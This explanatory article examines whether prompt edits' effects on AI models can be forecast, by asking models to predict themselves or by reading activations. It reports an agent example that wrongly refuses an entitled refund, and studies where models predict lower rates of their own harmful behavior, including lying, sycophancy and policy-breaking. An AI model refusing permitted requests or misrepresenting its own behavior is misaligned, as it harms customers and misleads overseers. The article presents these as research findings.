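When a model answers a single question, an edit affects only one output. But an agent works in a loop, where the harness puts the result of each action into the model's next prompt, as Anthropic explains in an account of its SWE-bench tests. An edit that changes one action therefore also changes the input to every later step.

Suppose the shop's support assistant can look up orders, check whether an order qualifies for a refund, search the help center and issue refunds. The team adds "Best source for questions about refunds" to the description of the help-center search. A customer then writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back.

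| Step | Old description | New description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the order, which arrived 20 days ago | Looks up the order, which arrived 20 days ago |
| 2 | Checks the order and learns that damaged goods qualify for 60 days | Searches the help center and finds an article on the 14-day return period |
| 3 | Asks for a photo, which the customer sends | Searches for exceptions to the 14 days and finds none |
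| 4 | Issues the refund | Looks up discounts for the customer |
| 5 | Confirms the refund | Refuses the refund and offers 10 percent off a new kettle |

The assistant runs the same model and has the same refund policy in both cases. An engineer could easily have forecast that the new description would lead to more help-center searches. To forecast the refusal, the engineer would also have needed to know which article the search would return, that the article didn't mention damaged goods, and that the assistant would rely on it instead of checking the order.

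The number of possible action sequences grows quickly as a run gets longer. If an agent has three plausible actions at each step, there are 243 possible sequences of five actions, even before counting the different results each tool might return. An edit is also more likely to change a longer run. If an edit has a 2 percent chance of changing the action at each step, and these chances are independent, it changes at least one action in about 10 percent of five-step runs and 55 percent of 40-step runs. In the tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, Claude Code averaged 41 to 57 steps per task, depending on the set of tasks and the instruction file.

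Changing how an agent works doesn't always change its results. The instruction files changed which commands the agents ran and how much they explored, but had little measurable effect on how many tasks they solved. An agent that reads the wrong file can notice and read another one. The serious cases are those where the agent does something it can't easily undo or gets false information it has no reason to question, as with the help-center article.

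Random variation spreads through a run, so two runs of the same configuration can take different steps. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points between runs even at temperature zero.

The effect on the next action is easier to forecast or measure. A team can take a recorded run, stop it just before the model chooses a tool, and sample the next call several times with each tool description. Faghih and colleagues tested this kind of single choice, which takes little work because nobody has to run the tools. In the kettle example, the test would show the model switching from checking the order to searching the help center. To find out whether customers lose refunds, the team would have to let the runs continue, with real or simulated tools.

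## Asking a model to predict its own behavior

The quickest way to forecast an edit's effect is to ask the model, which takes one request and no test run. In the kettle example, the team could show the model both versions of the tool description along with the customer's message, and ask which tool it would call with each version. But an engineer or another capable model could also make this prediction. The model's own answer deserves extra weight only if the model has privileged access, meaning information about its behavior that an equally trained outside observer lacks.

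### Models trained to predict themselves

The usual test for privileged access comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked a model to suppose it had received a certain prompt and to predict one property of its answer, such as the second character, or whether a numerical answer would be even. Predicting the whole answer would have been too easy, because the model could have just answered the prompt. The model had to reply at once, without written reasoning. The researchers then ran the prompt in a separate conversation to see how the model answered.

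Before training on this task, models predicted their own behavior about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 questions about its own behavior raised its accuracy from 32.6 to 49.4 percent on types of prompt that were not in its training examples. The improvement alone doesn't show privileged access, since the model could have learned its habits from the examples just as an outsider would. The researchers therefore trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behavior.

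| Model whose behavior was the target | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so differences in general ability can't explain the result. More examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2 percent. In another experiment, the researchers changed the trained GPT-4o's behavior by training it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without including any questions about itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, it predicted the new answer 35.4 percent of the time and the old one 21.7 percent.

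Binder and colleagues suggest that the models do this by self-simulation. A model asked for the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount" might arrive at "Fuji" partway through its internal computation and then pick out the "u". This would also explain why the models failed on longer outputs, since a model that has to reply at once can't first work out the whole text. When asked about the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

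The models were also no better than other models at predicting whether they would give in when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5 percent of the time. Companies that edit prompts care much more about this kind of behavior, and about long tasks, than about the second letter of an answer.

Some researchers also dispute the test. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that when two models are trained on different data, one may have an advantage that doesn't come from introspection. For example, Llama might learn Llama's habits from examples more easily than another model would, because they fit the way it already processes text. A fairer outside observer would be a model trained in almost the same way that still behaves differently enough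 to make the comparison informative.

### Questions about prompt edits

The self-modeling benchmark by Zeng and colleagues is closer to what a company needs, because many of its questions are about changes to a prompt. It uses problems from four public datasets, covering mathematics, programming, safety and social bias, and makes one of 17 short edits to each. For example, an edit might add a false hint that the answer is 42, a demand for a certain format, or a warning that similar requests have caused harm.

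To find out what an edit really does, the researchers sample answers to both prompts. Two programs can differ in countless harmless ways, so for programming problems they check one feature, such as whether the code contains a loop. The benchmark has nine kinds of question, which the model answers in a separate conversation:

| Task | Question for the model | Source of the true answer |
|---|---|---|
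| Flip decision | Will this edit change your answer? | Most common answers to the two prompts |
| Flip rate | How likely is this edit to change your answer? | Share of pairs, one answer from each prompt, that differ |
| Perturbation choice | Which of three edits is most likely to change your answer? | Flip rate for each edit |
| Component attribution | Which of three parts of the prompt affects your answer most? | Flip rate after removing each part |
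| Edit proposal | What small edit would change your answer? | A run of the prompt with that edit |
| Output prediction | What will you write? | The actual output |
| Feature rate | How often will your output have this feature? | Share of sampled outputs that have it |
| Self-accuracy | How likely are you to be right? | Share of sampled answers that are right |
| Confidence recall | How confident were you in your answer? | The confidence the model gave with its answer |

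In one problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so their combined weight is 125 + 498 = 623 pounds. The edit adds a remark that Alex's recorded weight in this dataset is 497 pounds. With the remark, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 of 10 samples and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10. But when the researchers showed each model the two prompts and asked whether its answer would differ, both models answered no, explaining that they would calculate Alex's weight from the stated relationship and disregard the remark.

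In the actual samples, both models noticed the contradiction but usually treated the remark as an instruction to use 497. They had instead predicted a sensible way to solve the problem, which an outsider might also have guessed.

Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction. The benchmark counts it as correct because only 3 of Opus's 10 answers changed to 622 and its most common answer stayed the same. But for a company that measures behavior rates, an edit that makes about 30 percent of answers wrong has a large effect, and Opus's "no" failed to predict it.

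Opus made a similar mistake about which part of a prompt mattered. It had to work out how many hours two people would need for a 360-piece puzzle at six pieces a minute, with an instruction to give a smaller number than it calculated. Opus predicted that removing this instruction would change its answer the most. But Opus had ignored the instruction in all five samples and correctly answered one hour, so removing the instruction changed nothing. Removing the request for hours changed the answer every time, usually to 60. Opus apparently predicted a strong effect because the odd instruction stood out in the text, and a person reading the prompt could easily make the same mistake.

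### What the skill score measures

The skill score is the model's score minus the dummy predictor's score. When only 5 percent of edits change its answer, always predicting "no" scores 0.95, so a perfect forecaster's skill score would be only 0.05, compared with 0.5 if half the edits changed the answer. A low skill score can therefore mean that the model forecasts badly or that its answers rarely change.

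The score also treats a false alarm and a missed change as equally bad. Suppose 5 of 100 edits change the answer, and a model predicts a change for 10 edits, including 4 of those 5. It makes 6 false alarms and misses 1 change, so it scores 0.93 and has a skill of −0.02. Yet these predictions would be very useful to a team that could test only 10 edits, since 10 random edits would most likely include none of the 5.

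The flip rate has a different problem, which is that it includes the model's ordinary randomness, because it compares every answer to the original prompt with every answer to the edited one. If a model answers "yes" half the time and an edit has no effect, the flip rate is still 50 percent. The flip rate therefore doesn't measure how much the edit changed the rate of a behavior, and a model that correctly predicted no change would lose points.

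### Results for 18 models

The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147 across the nine tasks. The highest possible average was about 0.54, not the maximum of 1 that Zeng and colleagues use for comparison, because the dummy predictor always scores at least 0.5 on yes-or-no questions, a third on choices between three options and 0.75 on numerical estimates.

The average is also a poor measure of how well a model forecasts the effects of edits. Much of the total comes from two free-text tasks on which the dummy predictor scores zero, so a model's entire score on them counts as skill. In one of these tasks, the model must write an edit that changes its answer, which tests whether it can cause a change more than whether it can forecast one.

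To save money, the researchers sampled each prompt only once for this comparison. They requested temperature zero, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's models always run at temperature 1 when reasoning is on. Some of the recorded changes were therefore probably random, and no forecaster could have predicted them. In a check on Llama 3.1 8B, taking more samples had little effect on average skill, but this small model isn't forced to run at temperature 1.

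Even with these reservations, the results don't suggest that better models alone will solve the problem. On the flip decision, some small and mid-sized models had more skill than several frontier models. Extra reasoning helped some model families and hurt others. Poor wording doesn't seem to be the cause, because rewording the questions for six frontier models changed the average score on five of the tasks by at most 0.02.

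The researchers trained three open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct predictions, and all three improved on datasets they had not trained on. To make the training examples, a helper model wrote edits meant either to change the target model's answer or to leave it alone. The edits often didn't have the intended effect, so the researchers had to test them and send the failures back for revision. Training on one kind of question often improved the answers to others, though unevenly. In a separate test, the researchers trained the models only on long conversations, where they had to predict how an early change would affect a judge's score at the end. This improved Llama and GPT-OSS on the main benchmark but made Qwen worse.

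Zeng and colleagues then asked the trained models to predict each other's behavior, as in *Looking Inward*. Qwen predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did. But self-prediction had an advantage in the pairing of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, at least on the flip rate. The training seems mostly to have taught the models how prompts affect language models in general. That is still useful for forecasting, but it gives a company no reason to use its product's own model as the forecaster if another model forecasts better.

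### Self-reports as advice for rewriting a prompt

A self-report that isn't accurate enough to replace a test could still be useful, for instance by suggesting what to fix. In an appendix, Zeng and colleagues tested this with models that graded chatbot answers from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. They deliberately gave the graders bad instructions, which demanded both thoroughness and brevity and used the same criteria for every quality. In each of five rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the instructions after receiving either the grader's results on ten examples or the grader's own account of how it made its decisions. The researchers then compared the final grades with human grades on 75 new answers.

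For every untrained grader, including three Claude models, Opus wrote better instructions from the grader's results than from its self-reports. The self-reports described conflicts in the instructions that did not affect the grades, which led Opus to fix the wrong problems.

After self-modeling training, self-reports became the better predictor of behavior in all three open model families, but this result comes from one of 13 trained versions in each family. The researchers chose the version with the largest gap in favor of self-reports, so part of the gap is probably luck. The GPT-OSS result is more convincing because self-reports were also the better predictor on average across all its trained versions.

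One run they describe in detail, which used GPT-OSS to grade verbosity, shows another difficulty. The numbers below are the average squared error on the new answers, where lower is better.

| Grader | Opus saw the results | Opus saw the self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.427 | 0.813 |
| Trained to predict its own output | 2.800 | 0.613 |

The trained grader predicted much more accurately with the self-report, but the untrained grader with plain results had the lowest error. These results come from only one run, and the paper describes the effects as small overall. For now, a self-report is best used as a list of things to test.

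### Descriptions that fit any AI assistant

A model's statements about itself may be true of almost all models, just as many statements people make about themselves are true of almost everyone. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this on nine evaluations, covering behavior such as discrimination, lying under pressure, breaking company policy and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. They used nine models, three of them frontier models run both with and without reasoning.

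The researchers measured how often each model showed a behavior under many conditions and asked the model to predict those rates. When the behavior was giving in to objections, each condition was a school or university subject, since a model might give in more often on law than on chemistry. The main score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behavior. A model that predicted the same rate for every condition scored zero.

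| Who makes the prediction | Information available | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| A separate model acting as analyst | The same measured rates | +0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | +0.24 |
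| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | +0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself, averaged | The exact test questions | +0.35 |

When a model saw only a description of the situation, its statements about itself were almost useless for predicting its behavior. Showing it the exact questions helped, but asking it about AI agents in general worked just as well. The difference between the two correlations, +0.24 and +0.28, could easily be chance, and even 0.28 accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in behavior.

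Averaging several predictions removes some of their noise, which gives the other models' answers an advantage over a single model's answer and makes their +0.35 less damaging than it looks. A fairer comparison correlates each model's predictions with its own behavior (+0.27) and with the other models' behavior (+0.25). If the models had been describing themselves in particular, the first correlation should have been clearly higher.

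The models differed a lot in whether they followed company policy, so this result wasn't because they all behaved alike, though most of them did find the same subjects hard on ordinary exam questions. Frontier models didn't predict their own behavior significantly better than smaller ones, but the uncertainty is wide enough to allow a modest improvement. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for how other models behaved in the same conditions, predictions made with the exact questions still added a little information. This is a small sign that the predictions captured something specific to each model, but a good reading of the questions could have provided the same information.

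Models consistently predicted different rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. When they were given the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves.

If a model understated its harmful behavior by the same amount before and after an edit, the error would matter less for forecasting the edit's effect than for judging the model's safety, because it would cancel when one prediction was subtracted from the other, as a judge's constant bias does. But models often predicted that they would almost never do something harmful, whatever the situation. Such predictions would show almost no effect from an edit, however large the real effect was.

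The best predictor of a model's behavior was the average measured behavior of the other models, with a correlation of +0.53. This suggests that a team that can't test an edit on its own model might learn more by testing it on similar models than by asking its own model to predict the effect. Testing on similar models probably works better for changes in content than for changes in formatting, because in the FormatSpread experiments the better of two formats on one model was often the worse one on another. Blandfort and Pawar compared situations rather than versions of a system prompt, so their correlations may not hold exactly for prompt edits.

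### Evidence that models know something about themselves

Other studies are more favorable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations of its decisions help other models predict what it will do. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the predictions that were wrong without them. Larger models did not reliably give more useful explanations. These gains are large enough to be useful, but explanations have an advantage over forecasts because the model has already made the decision. In the weight problem, GPT-5.5's reasoning during the actual run showed why it chose 622, while its forecast did not.

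*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports privileged access in frontier models not specially trained for it. Its benchmark is designed to separate real self-knowledge from what an outsider could infer. Performance did not carry over easily between models or tasks, so a good result on one kind of question is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

The strongest evidence comes from training models to make these predictions. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to state whether removing a particular part of a prompt would change its response. In one task, which is very close to forecasting the effect of a prompt edit, the model had to state whether its decision to refuse depended on a system prompt that gave the user a role.

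The researchers trained the model to explain its own behavior, using correct answers drawn from its behavior before training. Because training can change behavior, they also penalized the model for departing from its earlier responses. Its behavior still changed somewhat, so some of the training answers became outdated. In new cases where the old and current behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched its current behavior 79 percent of the time for hints in exam questions, 82 percent for moral judgments of Reddit posts and 63 percent for refusals. If the model had merely learned the training answers, its explanations would have matched its old behavior more often, as they did when the researchers removed the penalty.

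They also copied internal activity from one prompt's run into another's and measured how this shifted the response and the explanation. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. The response and the explanation therefore seem to share much of the same internal computation, as self-simulation would require. (A separate predictor could try to read that activity directly, without asking the model anything.)

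These results partly address a problem that Blandfort and Pawar found. Training models on records of their own behavior changed that behavior, so the models' predictions partly described what they used to do. The penalty limits that change, and the explanations reflect whatever change remains. But Guo and colleagues told the model which part of the prompt might matter and asked about one prompt at a time. Their weakest result was on refusals, where the model wrote a full response rather than a short answer.

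Much of the disagreement between these studies may come from whether the model predicts its behavior on one prompt or across many. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's short answer to a prompt exists somewhere in the computation that handles the prompt, so training can teach the model to report it. A rate across many conversations doesn't exist in any single computation. If they are right, a trained model might be good at predicting whether a new tool description changes its next tool call for one customer, but bad at predicting how often it will refuse refunds over a month. The team could ask the model about a thousand requests one by one and add up the answers, but for short responses that would take about as much compute as running the requests.

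A team that asks a model how an edit will change its behavior should ask more than once. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against relying on a single explanation, since a model's explanations vary between runs, just as its answers do. It also cites experiments in which asking for an explanation made the model's answers worse, so questions about an edit should go in a separate conversation from the test.

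### Letting the model query a copy of itself

When people try to judge what they would have thought without knowing some fact, the fact still influences them. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether language models have the same difficulty. They wrote 65 scenarios that called for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each had eight versions with different combinations of race and gender, and a ninth that mentioned neither, to show what the model would have decided without that information.

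The researchers then gave two models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1, the versions with race and gender, and asked for the decision they would have made without knowing either. They measured each response as the log odds of "yes" against "no". The table shows how far these responses were, on average, from the responses to the version without race or gender.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
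| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you had read only the version without them, shown here | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| Estimate your decision if you hadn't known them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Asking the models to imagine not knowing made their responses less like the ones they gave when they really didn't know, so the imagined decisions were worse than the ordinary ones as forecasts of what the models would do with a different prompt. The distances somewhat exaggerate the practical difference, because the odds of a "yes" can change a lot when it goes only from very likely to almost certain. The instructions did reduce the average bias for or against particular groups.

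The third row is the most relevant to whether longer reasoning will help. By reasoning at length, a model could write out the edited prompt, draft an answer to it and report the result. In that row, the conversation already contained the edited text, and the model still didn't respond as it would have in a fresh conversation. Everything earlier in the conversation, including the original prompt and the request to predict, remains part of the model's input.

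The researchers also gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model. When the researchers supplied the copy's answer to the prompt without race or gender, both models usually adopted it, and their responses came closer to the true ones than with no instruction. In a similar test on disputes between the user and another person, GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83 percent of the time when it favored the user and 76 percent when it didn't. So a model may report a slightly different answer even after seeing the copy's.

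The models were worse at using the tool on their own. When told to estimate what they would have decided, GPT-4.1 called the copy in 35 percent of cases and Qwen in 8 percent. Some of their prompts to the copy still contained "he" or "she", and some left out the question. In the main test, Christian and Mazor wrote the prompts to the copy and gave the model the copy's answers, so that test shows what a model does with the right information, but not that it can reliably get that information itself.

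Querying a copy of the model measures its behavior rather than forecasting it, because the copy runs on the changed prompt. A company that asks an assistant about a proposed edit should find out whether the assistant ran anything before it answered. If it did, the answer is based on a small test, which has the usual sampling error and covers only what the copy was given. In the kettle example, a copy with the new tool description but no order records or help-center articles could show which tool the model calls first, but not whether the customer gets the refund.

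## Reading the effect of a prompt from a model's internal activations

Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to predict the effect of a prompt edit from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the prompt. They run the model on the edited prompt, record the activations before it writes anything, and predict its behavior from them. Asking the model about the edit works only if it can put the answer into words, and this method avoids that requirement. It is still a forecast, because nobody samples a response. It is also quick, because a model can process a whole prompt at once but has to write its answer one token at a time.

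### Activations, directions and features

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Qwen3.5-9B, a mid-sized open model, computes 4,096 per token at each layer. The activations at the prompt's last token are especially useful because each token's activations can draw only on that token and the ones before it. As *PreMaQ* (2026) explains, only the last token's activations can therefore reflect the whole prompt.

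A single activation rarely means much, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. If the points for polite replies tend to lie on one side of the points for rude ones, the line from the rude average to the polite average is a direction for politeness. A new point's position along that line, called its projection, is a number that estimates how polite the text is.

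A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large catalog. Nobody chooses the features in advance. The catalog for one layer of a small model might hold 16,384 features, with only a few active at any token. To find out what a feature represents, people look at the text that activates it most. For example, one feature responds to the word "throw" in program code that signals an error.

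A model's activations contain information about the answer to come. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used the prompt's activations to predict properties of the response, such as its length and the multiple-choice answer at its end. *No Answer Needed* used activations to predict whether models with 7 to 70 billion parameters would answer a question correctly, and these predictions were better than the models' own stated confidence. But these results come from comparing different questions, while forecasting the effect of an edit requires comparing two versions of one prompt.

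### Counting features to rank prompts

*Predictive Prompt Analysis* (Lee, Kang and Yoo, 2025) presents the Syntactic Prevalence Analyzer, a tool for choosing between prompts without running them on a full benchmark. Suppose a developer wants a model's code to include a try-except clause, which tells a program what to do when an error occurs. The developer could write "Write an exception handler", "It might be helpful to add an exception handler" or "Please, with all my heart, include an exception handler". The tool ranks such instructions by how often it predicts they will produce the clause.

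It first looks for features related to the target. It gives the model two short conversations that end in the same stub of code. The positive one asks for an example of a try-except clause, and the negative one only asks for an example. For each feature τ, the tool adds up the activation A over the tokens of the stub and subtracts one total from the other:

d(τ) = Σ A(τ, x) − Σ A(τ, y),

where x runs over the positive conversation's tokens and y over the negative one's. The subtraction removes features that respond to any request for code. The tool keeps the five features with the largest differences.

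Next, it combines each instruction with the same ten programming problems and has the model process the resulting prompts. The instruction's score is

P = Σ Σ f(τ, p),

where f is the share of tokens in prompt p at which feature τ is active, and the sums run over the five features and ten prompts. A feature that is active on 6 of a prompt's 60 tokens adds 0.1 to the score.

To check the rankings, Lee and colleagues had the model write code for all 427 problems in a benchmark and counted how often the target appeared. They compared the tool with a shortcut, sampling ten outputs per instruction. Half of the tests varied the wording of the instructions, and the other half varied the number of worked examples in the prompt. The table shows each method's correlations with the full count.

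| Target and what varied | Ten sampled outputs | Tool, first layer | Tool, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try-except clauses, wording | 0.743 | 0.972 | 0.978 |
| Try-except clauses, examples | 0.744 | 0.956 | 0.959 |
| Comments, wording | 0.743 | 0.687 | 0.751 |
| Comments, examples | 0.740 | 0.941 | 0.908 |
| Print statements, wording | 0.740 | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| Print statements, examples | 0.725 | 0.953 | 0.923 |
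| Average | 0.740 | 0.911 | 0.918 |

The tool took 42 seconds on average, or 0.4 percent of the 9,892 seconds the full benchmark took. The ten samples took 225 seconds.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the sets of instructions had only five to eight entries and the sets with worked examples had only four or five. With five entries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Each set also included an entry with no instruction or no example. A method that could only tell this entry apart from the others could still score well if the others had similar effects.

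The first-layer results also raise a doubt about what the tool measures. The average correlation there was almost as high as at layer 16, even though the model has barely begun to combine words at the first layer. The tool may mostly detect how much of the prompt is about exception handlers. Counting the relevant words might have worked nearly as well, but Lee and colleagues didn't test that.

The comment instructions were the hardest test because three of the eight were meant to stop the model from writing comments. A count of comment-related features could easily rank these too high, since "don't write comments" is as much about comments as "write comments" is. At layer 16, the tool was no better on these instructions than ten samples. It did better at layer 9, with a correlation of 0.887, but that layer was the worst for try-except instructions, at 0.633. A developer who hadn't already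 run the benchmark wouldn't know which layer to use.

These experiments all used Gemma-2-2b, which has about 2 billion parameters, and targets that a program can count. Lee and colleagues describe predicting such code structures as fairly artificial. The score also only ranks the instructions, so the developer can't learn from it whether the best one produces the clause in 30 percent of programs or 90 percent. For a model this small, using the score instead of sampling saves about three minutes. The saving would matter more for a large model that writes long answers.

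### Persona vectors

Companies usually care more about traits such as flattery or hostility than about try-except clauses. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, introduced a way to find directions for such traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the method needs only a description of the trait in words.

A language model uses the description to write pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. For empathy, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) used one prompt that asked for deep understanding and compassion and another that asked for detachment. The model under study then answers the same set of questions under each prompt, including questions such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the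 trait, and the researchers discard answers that didn't follow their prompt. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations over the remaining answers of each kind.

To forecast what a new system prompt will do, researchers take the activations at the end of the prompt, a, and project them onto the persona vector, b:

s = (a · b) / ‖b‖.

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, and ‖b‖ is the vector's length. For example, if the vectors had two numbers instead of thousands, b could be (3, 4), which has length 5. A prompt with activations (2, 1) would then score (6 + 4) / 5 = 2. If an edit moved the activations to (4, 2), the score would rise to 4, and the forecast would be a stronger trait.

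Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between this projection and the trait in the responses across system prompts that ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it. The correlation was much weaker among prompts of the same type. Suppose half of the prompts tell the model to flatter people and produce flattery scores averaging 80, while the other half tell it to be frank and produce scores averaging 10, with a standard deviation of 10 within each half. A predictor that only recognizes which half a prompt belongs to would have a correlation of about 0.96 with the measured scores, but it would be useless for comparing two versions of a frank prompt, which is the kind of comparison most edits require.

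Karny and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, for people designing their own chatbots. To check it, they had another model write 25 system prompts per trait, requesting the trait at levels from 1 to 5. The requested level accounted for 73 to 90 percent of the variation in the projection for empathy, sociality, formality, humor and toxicity, 56 to 57 percent for sycophancy and for being encouraging, and 34 percent for hallucination (making up facts). But this test compared the projection with what the prompt requested, not with what the chatbot did, and a model can correctly process a request for honesty and still invent facts.

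The projection also changed for reasons that probably have little to do with behavior. Shorter prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and scores were only stable for complete sentences with proper punctuation. Shortening a prompt could therefore look like a change in personality. A team could estimate this error by first scoring several rewordings of its prompt that shouldn't change behavior.

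In a study with 80 people, Karny and colleagues showed half of them a chart of their chatbot's predicted traits. Those who saw the chart trusted their chatbot more (5.6 on a 7-point scale, against 5.1), but they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behavior, and they didn't revise their prompts more often. Before seeing any chart, participants had misjudged the scores for 11 of 15 traits. Karny and colleagues take this to mean that people predict chatbots badly. The scores could also have been wrong, since nobody compared them or the participants' guesses with the chatbots' actual replies.

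Another weakness is that the projection uses activations from the end of the system prompt, before the user has written anything. To catch the problem with Grok's tone instruction, someone would have needed to add hostile threads to the prompt and take the projection at the end of the combined text.

### Forecasting the activations of the answer

A persona vector comes from the activations of whole answers, but the forecast applies it to the last token of the prompt, where the model may represent the trait differently. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) tried instead to predict the answer's activations. It had Qwen3.5-9B answer each of 500,000 prompts from real conversations four times, averaged the activations over each answer, and trained separate networks to predict these averages from the prompt's activations.

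The forecasts of one of these networks accounted for 87 percent of the variation between new prompts from the same source. The figure was lower on two other collections: 73 percent on WeirdChat, a set of prompts that bring out unexpected behavior, and 68 percent on a test of following instructions. Another version predicted how much the answers to a prompt would vary. Its ranking of prompts by variability had a correlation of 0.83 with the measured ranking, so it might help a team find prompts with unstable answers before sampling any.

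He and Jiralerspong also tested whether the forecasts could predict bad behavior. They trained probes, which are simple statistical classifiers, to recognize behaviors such as deception in the activations of real answers, then applied the probes to the forecast activations. This method was more accurate than predicting behavior directly from the prompt's activations for all four groups of behaviors they examined, though sometimes only slightly.

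These tests compared thousands of unrelated prompts, but two versions of one system prompt produce much more similar answers. An error that is small compared with the differences between unrelated prompts could therefore be larger than an edit's entire effect. On WeirdChat, the forecast was closest to the right prompt's answers, among 2,660 candidates, only 53 percent of the time. That is far better than chance, but it suggests that the method would struggle to tell apart prompts that differ by a line. The forecasts are also specific to one set of generation settings and one conversation format, so changing either could require new training.

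### Side effects of steering

Researchers have made more direct forecasts of changes for steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations while it runs. The weights stay the same, as with a prompt edit. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, describe the change as

h′ = h + α n v,

where h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the direction for a behavior such as being concise, α is the strength, and n adjusts for the typical size of activations at that layer. They wanted to know what else changes when someone steers a model toward one behavior.

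First they measured the side effects. They listed 67 behaviors, from asking clarifying questions to refusing harmful requests, and steered three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters at several strengths. Each model produced about 128,000 responses, and a judge model scored each one from 1 to 4 on every behavior. Between a third and a half of the pairs of steered and scored behaviors showed a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points across the full range of strengths. In each model, about 64 percent of the variation followed a single pattern, which ranged from terse responses to ones with more explanation and initiative. If prompts behave similarly, an instruction to be brief could easily affect more than length, as the limit in Claude Code did.

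Many of the effects were asymmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 percent had opposite signs. Cosine similarity, the usual shortcut for judging whether two directions have similar effects, can't predict these opposite effects because it is the same from A to B as from B to A. A direction's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict how much it increased refusals.

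Ong and colleagues replaced the shortcut with two models trained only on ordinary, unsteered responses, fewer than 2,100 per model. One is a map, W, that predicts how activations at the steered layer carry over to a layer a few steps later. The other is a probe, r, that estimates a behavior's score from the activations at the later layer. To forecast the effect of steering along v on behavior j, they calculate

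Wv · r_j.

The map carries the added direction forward, and the probe estimates its effect on behavior j. The order of the two behaviors now matters, because the method represents the steered behavior by a direction and the affected behavior by a probe.

For each behavior, they compared the predicted ranking of side effects, from the largest decrease to the largest increase, with the measured one. The table shows the average rank correlation for behaviors whose steering results the forecaster hadn't seen.

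| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probe without the map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with the map | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copy the results of the most similar behavior already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Repeat the measurement on other prompts | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecasts beat cosine similarity but were far less accurate than direct measurement. Old measurements of a similar behavior also predicted better than the forecaster, as Blandfort and Pawar found when they predicted one model's behavior from other models' measured behavior.

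The size of a side effect depended mostly on which behavior was affected, since some behaviors change easily whatever a person steers. A list of the behaviors that had moved most in earlier experiments identified the largest effects better than the forecaster did, but making that list requires steering the model many times. The forecaster was more useful for predicting direction. Among the top tenth of predicted effects, it was right about whether the behavior would increase or decrease in 68 to 78 percent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction.

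These results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviors per model that the probes could reliably detect. The scores also depend on the judge. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but blind human ratings matched its ordering on only four of fifteen main behaviors.

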